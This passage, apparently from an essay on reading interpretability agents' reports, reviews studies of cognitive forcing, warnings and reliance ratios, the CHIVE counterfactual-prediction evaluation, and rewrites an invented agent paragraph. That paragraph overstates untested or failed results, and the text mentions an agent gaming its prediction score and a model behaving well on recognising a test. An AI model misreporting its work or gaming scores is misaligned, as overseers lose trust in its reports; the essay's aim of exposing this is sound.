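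Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half of the sample, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the share went from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant change. But both halves got much better at identifying the ingredient when the AI was wrong, and the paper reports no direct test of whether one half gained more than the other. The higher-scoring half trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler displays, while the other half rated the two about the same. Interpretability researchers probably resemble the higher-scoring half, so they might benefit most from forcing but also be the first to switch it off.

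A laboratory could adapt the method by showing readers an attention head's raw activity and the planned ablation, then having them write down the result they expect before they see the agent's interpretation. That would take a few minutes per claim. Workers in the experiment identified the ingredient 42% of the time without AI, but a researcher's first guess about an unstudied head may be much less accurate.

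### Warnings, highlighting and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 of their participants decide first. These American online workers answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and each of the others saw a version with one safeguard:

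- a sentence reminding them to verify the information
- highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- reasoning that supported an answer without stating it

The analysis covers only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. For these, Bo and colleagues calculated:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

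A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. If accepting a claim counts as following advice, the reader in the invented example has a ratio of 1.55 with plain reports and 1.10 with polished ones. The warning that made the reader accept a third fewer claims leaves the ratio at 1.10, correctly showing no improvement. As with false trust, a reader who rejects nearly everything can still score well. For example, someone who follows 10% of good advice and 2% of bad advice has a ratio of 5.

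On the LSAT questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people follow bad advice less often. They also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant. Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the ratio on these questions, and none of the three safeguards did on the jars. Working out an unstated answer took people significantly longer, and highlighting made them think less of the advice. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they had rightly done so.

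The reminder is easy to add, but its positive result comes from just two LSAT questions and is one success among several comparisons. In Skitka's flight simulator study, putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning as they get used to it, which seems likely for researchers who read agents' reports every day.

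### Asking an explanation to predict an experiment

A laboratory can test whether an explanation predicts anything, rather than try to change how people read. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built to collect experiments for such tests. CHIVE finds odd behaviour in a language model, and an agent then edits the prompt to learn what causes it.

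In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a small function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 responses. The agent's hypothesis was that the names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation took roughly 10 to 15 experiments and cost about $1.90 in AI use.

Karvonen and colleagues used the recorded outcomes to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations (its internal activity): a sparse autoencoder; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activations in prose; and an activation oracle, which answers questions about them. For each of 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and the edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour.

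Given only the conversation, Claude assigned a higher probability to the edit that worked than to the one that did not in 81.4% of randomly chosen pairs. With the tools, it did so in 80.8% to 81.2% of pairs. The tools did not improve GPT-5.5's results either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79.3% to 65.4% when it had the prose descriptions.

Those descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. They could also suggest a wrong cause. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up one called "xqc". Gemma had copied a default value from an unrelated part of the prompt, and changing that value eliminated the behaviour. But the descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Claude concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name. Claude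 had leaned towards the right prediction before it saw the descriptions.

Good writing does little to help an explanation pass a prediction test, because the wording doesn't affect how the model responds to an edited prompt. Nobody can predict the result from a vague explanation, even though it can sound right whatever happens. Plausibility doesn't help much either, since an agent had thought the failed edits were worth trying too.

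Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. They helped weaker models predict the experiments' results but made stronger models less accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

A correct prediction, like polished prose, is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a claim about an attention head. The agent predicts that ablating the head will lower accuracy, which has a 95% chance of happening if the claim is right and 90% if it is wrong. If accuracy falls, the reader's confidence should rise only to 71%. If the prediction instead had a 90% chance of coming true when the claim is right and 20% when it is wrong, success should raise confidence to 91% and failure should lower it to 23%.

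An agent that sees its prediction score can also learn to optimize for it, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did with its own score. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the experiments, or the agent should finish its explanation before learning what they are.

CHIVE tests explanations of behaviour, such as the effect of a variable's name, not claims about what a component does. Claude could not edit prompts or intervene on activations, because either would have nearly revealed the answer, so the result doesn't count against ablation or patching. In a commentary on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls it a fair test that lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects such tools to be most useful where nobody can run a clean experiment on the prompt, for example to learn whether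 a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive, and propose that investigators separate what the conversation shows from what only a tool reveals. Otherwise, a reader might credit the tool with a discovery that a model could have made without it. In four published case studies, researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

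### One paragraph, rewritten

The following invented paragraph is about a model that must choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

> Head 9.4 is the model's subject-tracking head. It attends to the subject noun (average attention 0.81) and carries the noun's number to the verb. Ablating it lowers accuracy from 94% to 71%, confirming this role. The mechanism is robust across sentence types.

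Comparing each claim with the agent's notebook, also invented, gives a less tidy picture.

| Claim | What the notebook contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The head contributes to the choice of verb | Ablation on 200 statements lowered accuracy from 94% to 71% | Tested by intervention |
| The head attends to the subject noun | Average attention of 0.81 on the same statements | Observed only |
| The head carries the noun's number | Five attempts at activation patching, all of which crashed | Failed: no result |
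| The role holds across sentence types | Ablation on 200 questions lowered accuracy from 92% to 91% | Failed: prediction not met |
| This is the model's main head for the job | No ablation of any other head | Untested |

Observation is the right way to establish where a head attends, so the label "observed only" does not weaken the attention claim. It would weaken the claim about carrying number, which is causal. The label "failed" needs a reason beside it, because a crash leaves the claim unresolved while a missed prediction is evidence against it. Here, even a missed prediction would not be conclusive, because backup heads may take over in questions.

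The agent could have written this instead:

> In 200 statements built on one pattern, ablating head 9.4 lowered accuracy from 94% to 71%, so the head helps determine the verb there. It placed 0.81 of its attention on the subject noun. I don't know whether its output carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural, because my patching test crashed five times. In 200 questions, ablating the head lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, so I found little sign that it plays the same role there. I did not ablate any other head. Copying the head's output from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet" should make "is" more likely if the output carries that information, and should change little if it carries only the noun's position.

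The new version is more than twice as long and harder to read, which may matter to a researcher with many reports to read. Its final prediction is worth the space because the two accounts of the head imply different results.

Some parts of this format have experimental support, but none of it comes from people reading interpretability reports. The plain "I don't know" follows Kim and colleagues' finding that first-person expressions of doubt made people agree less with an AI and answer more accurately. Asking readers for their own prediction before showing them the result would be a form of cognitive forcing. PaperTrail, the closest test of splitting a text into claims and linking them to evidence, lowered trust but did not show better judgement. CHIVE supports using predictions to evaluate explanations, but its predictors were language models, so it does not show that a prediction in a report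 makes human readers more discriminating.

The status labels are a proposal, as is the advice from Khan and colleagues to keep failed experiments visible. CHIVE provides a precedent, since its reports list refuted hypotheses beside supported ones, with the measured effect of each edit. Karvonen and colleagues compared that layout with a plain paragraph only as training data for models, and the layout brought no consistent benefit.

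An agent that fills in its own labels can also exaggerate in them. The software could instead take crashes and results directly from the log, or a second agent could check the labels, much as Goodfire uses critic agents. Neither safeguard would catch code that measured the wrong thing, but someone might find the mistake by rerunning and inspecting the code.

Even a label given in good faith can hide a partial result. CHIVE's report on the randomNum error marks as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful. Yet asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%. That 44-point drop is much larger than the 15 points that Karvonen and colleagues allow for an edit with no effect. Readers can see the partial effect only because the report gives the numbers beside the label.
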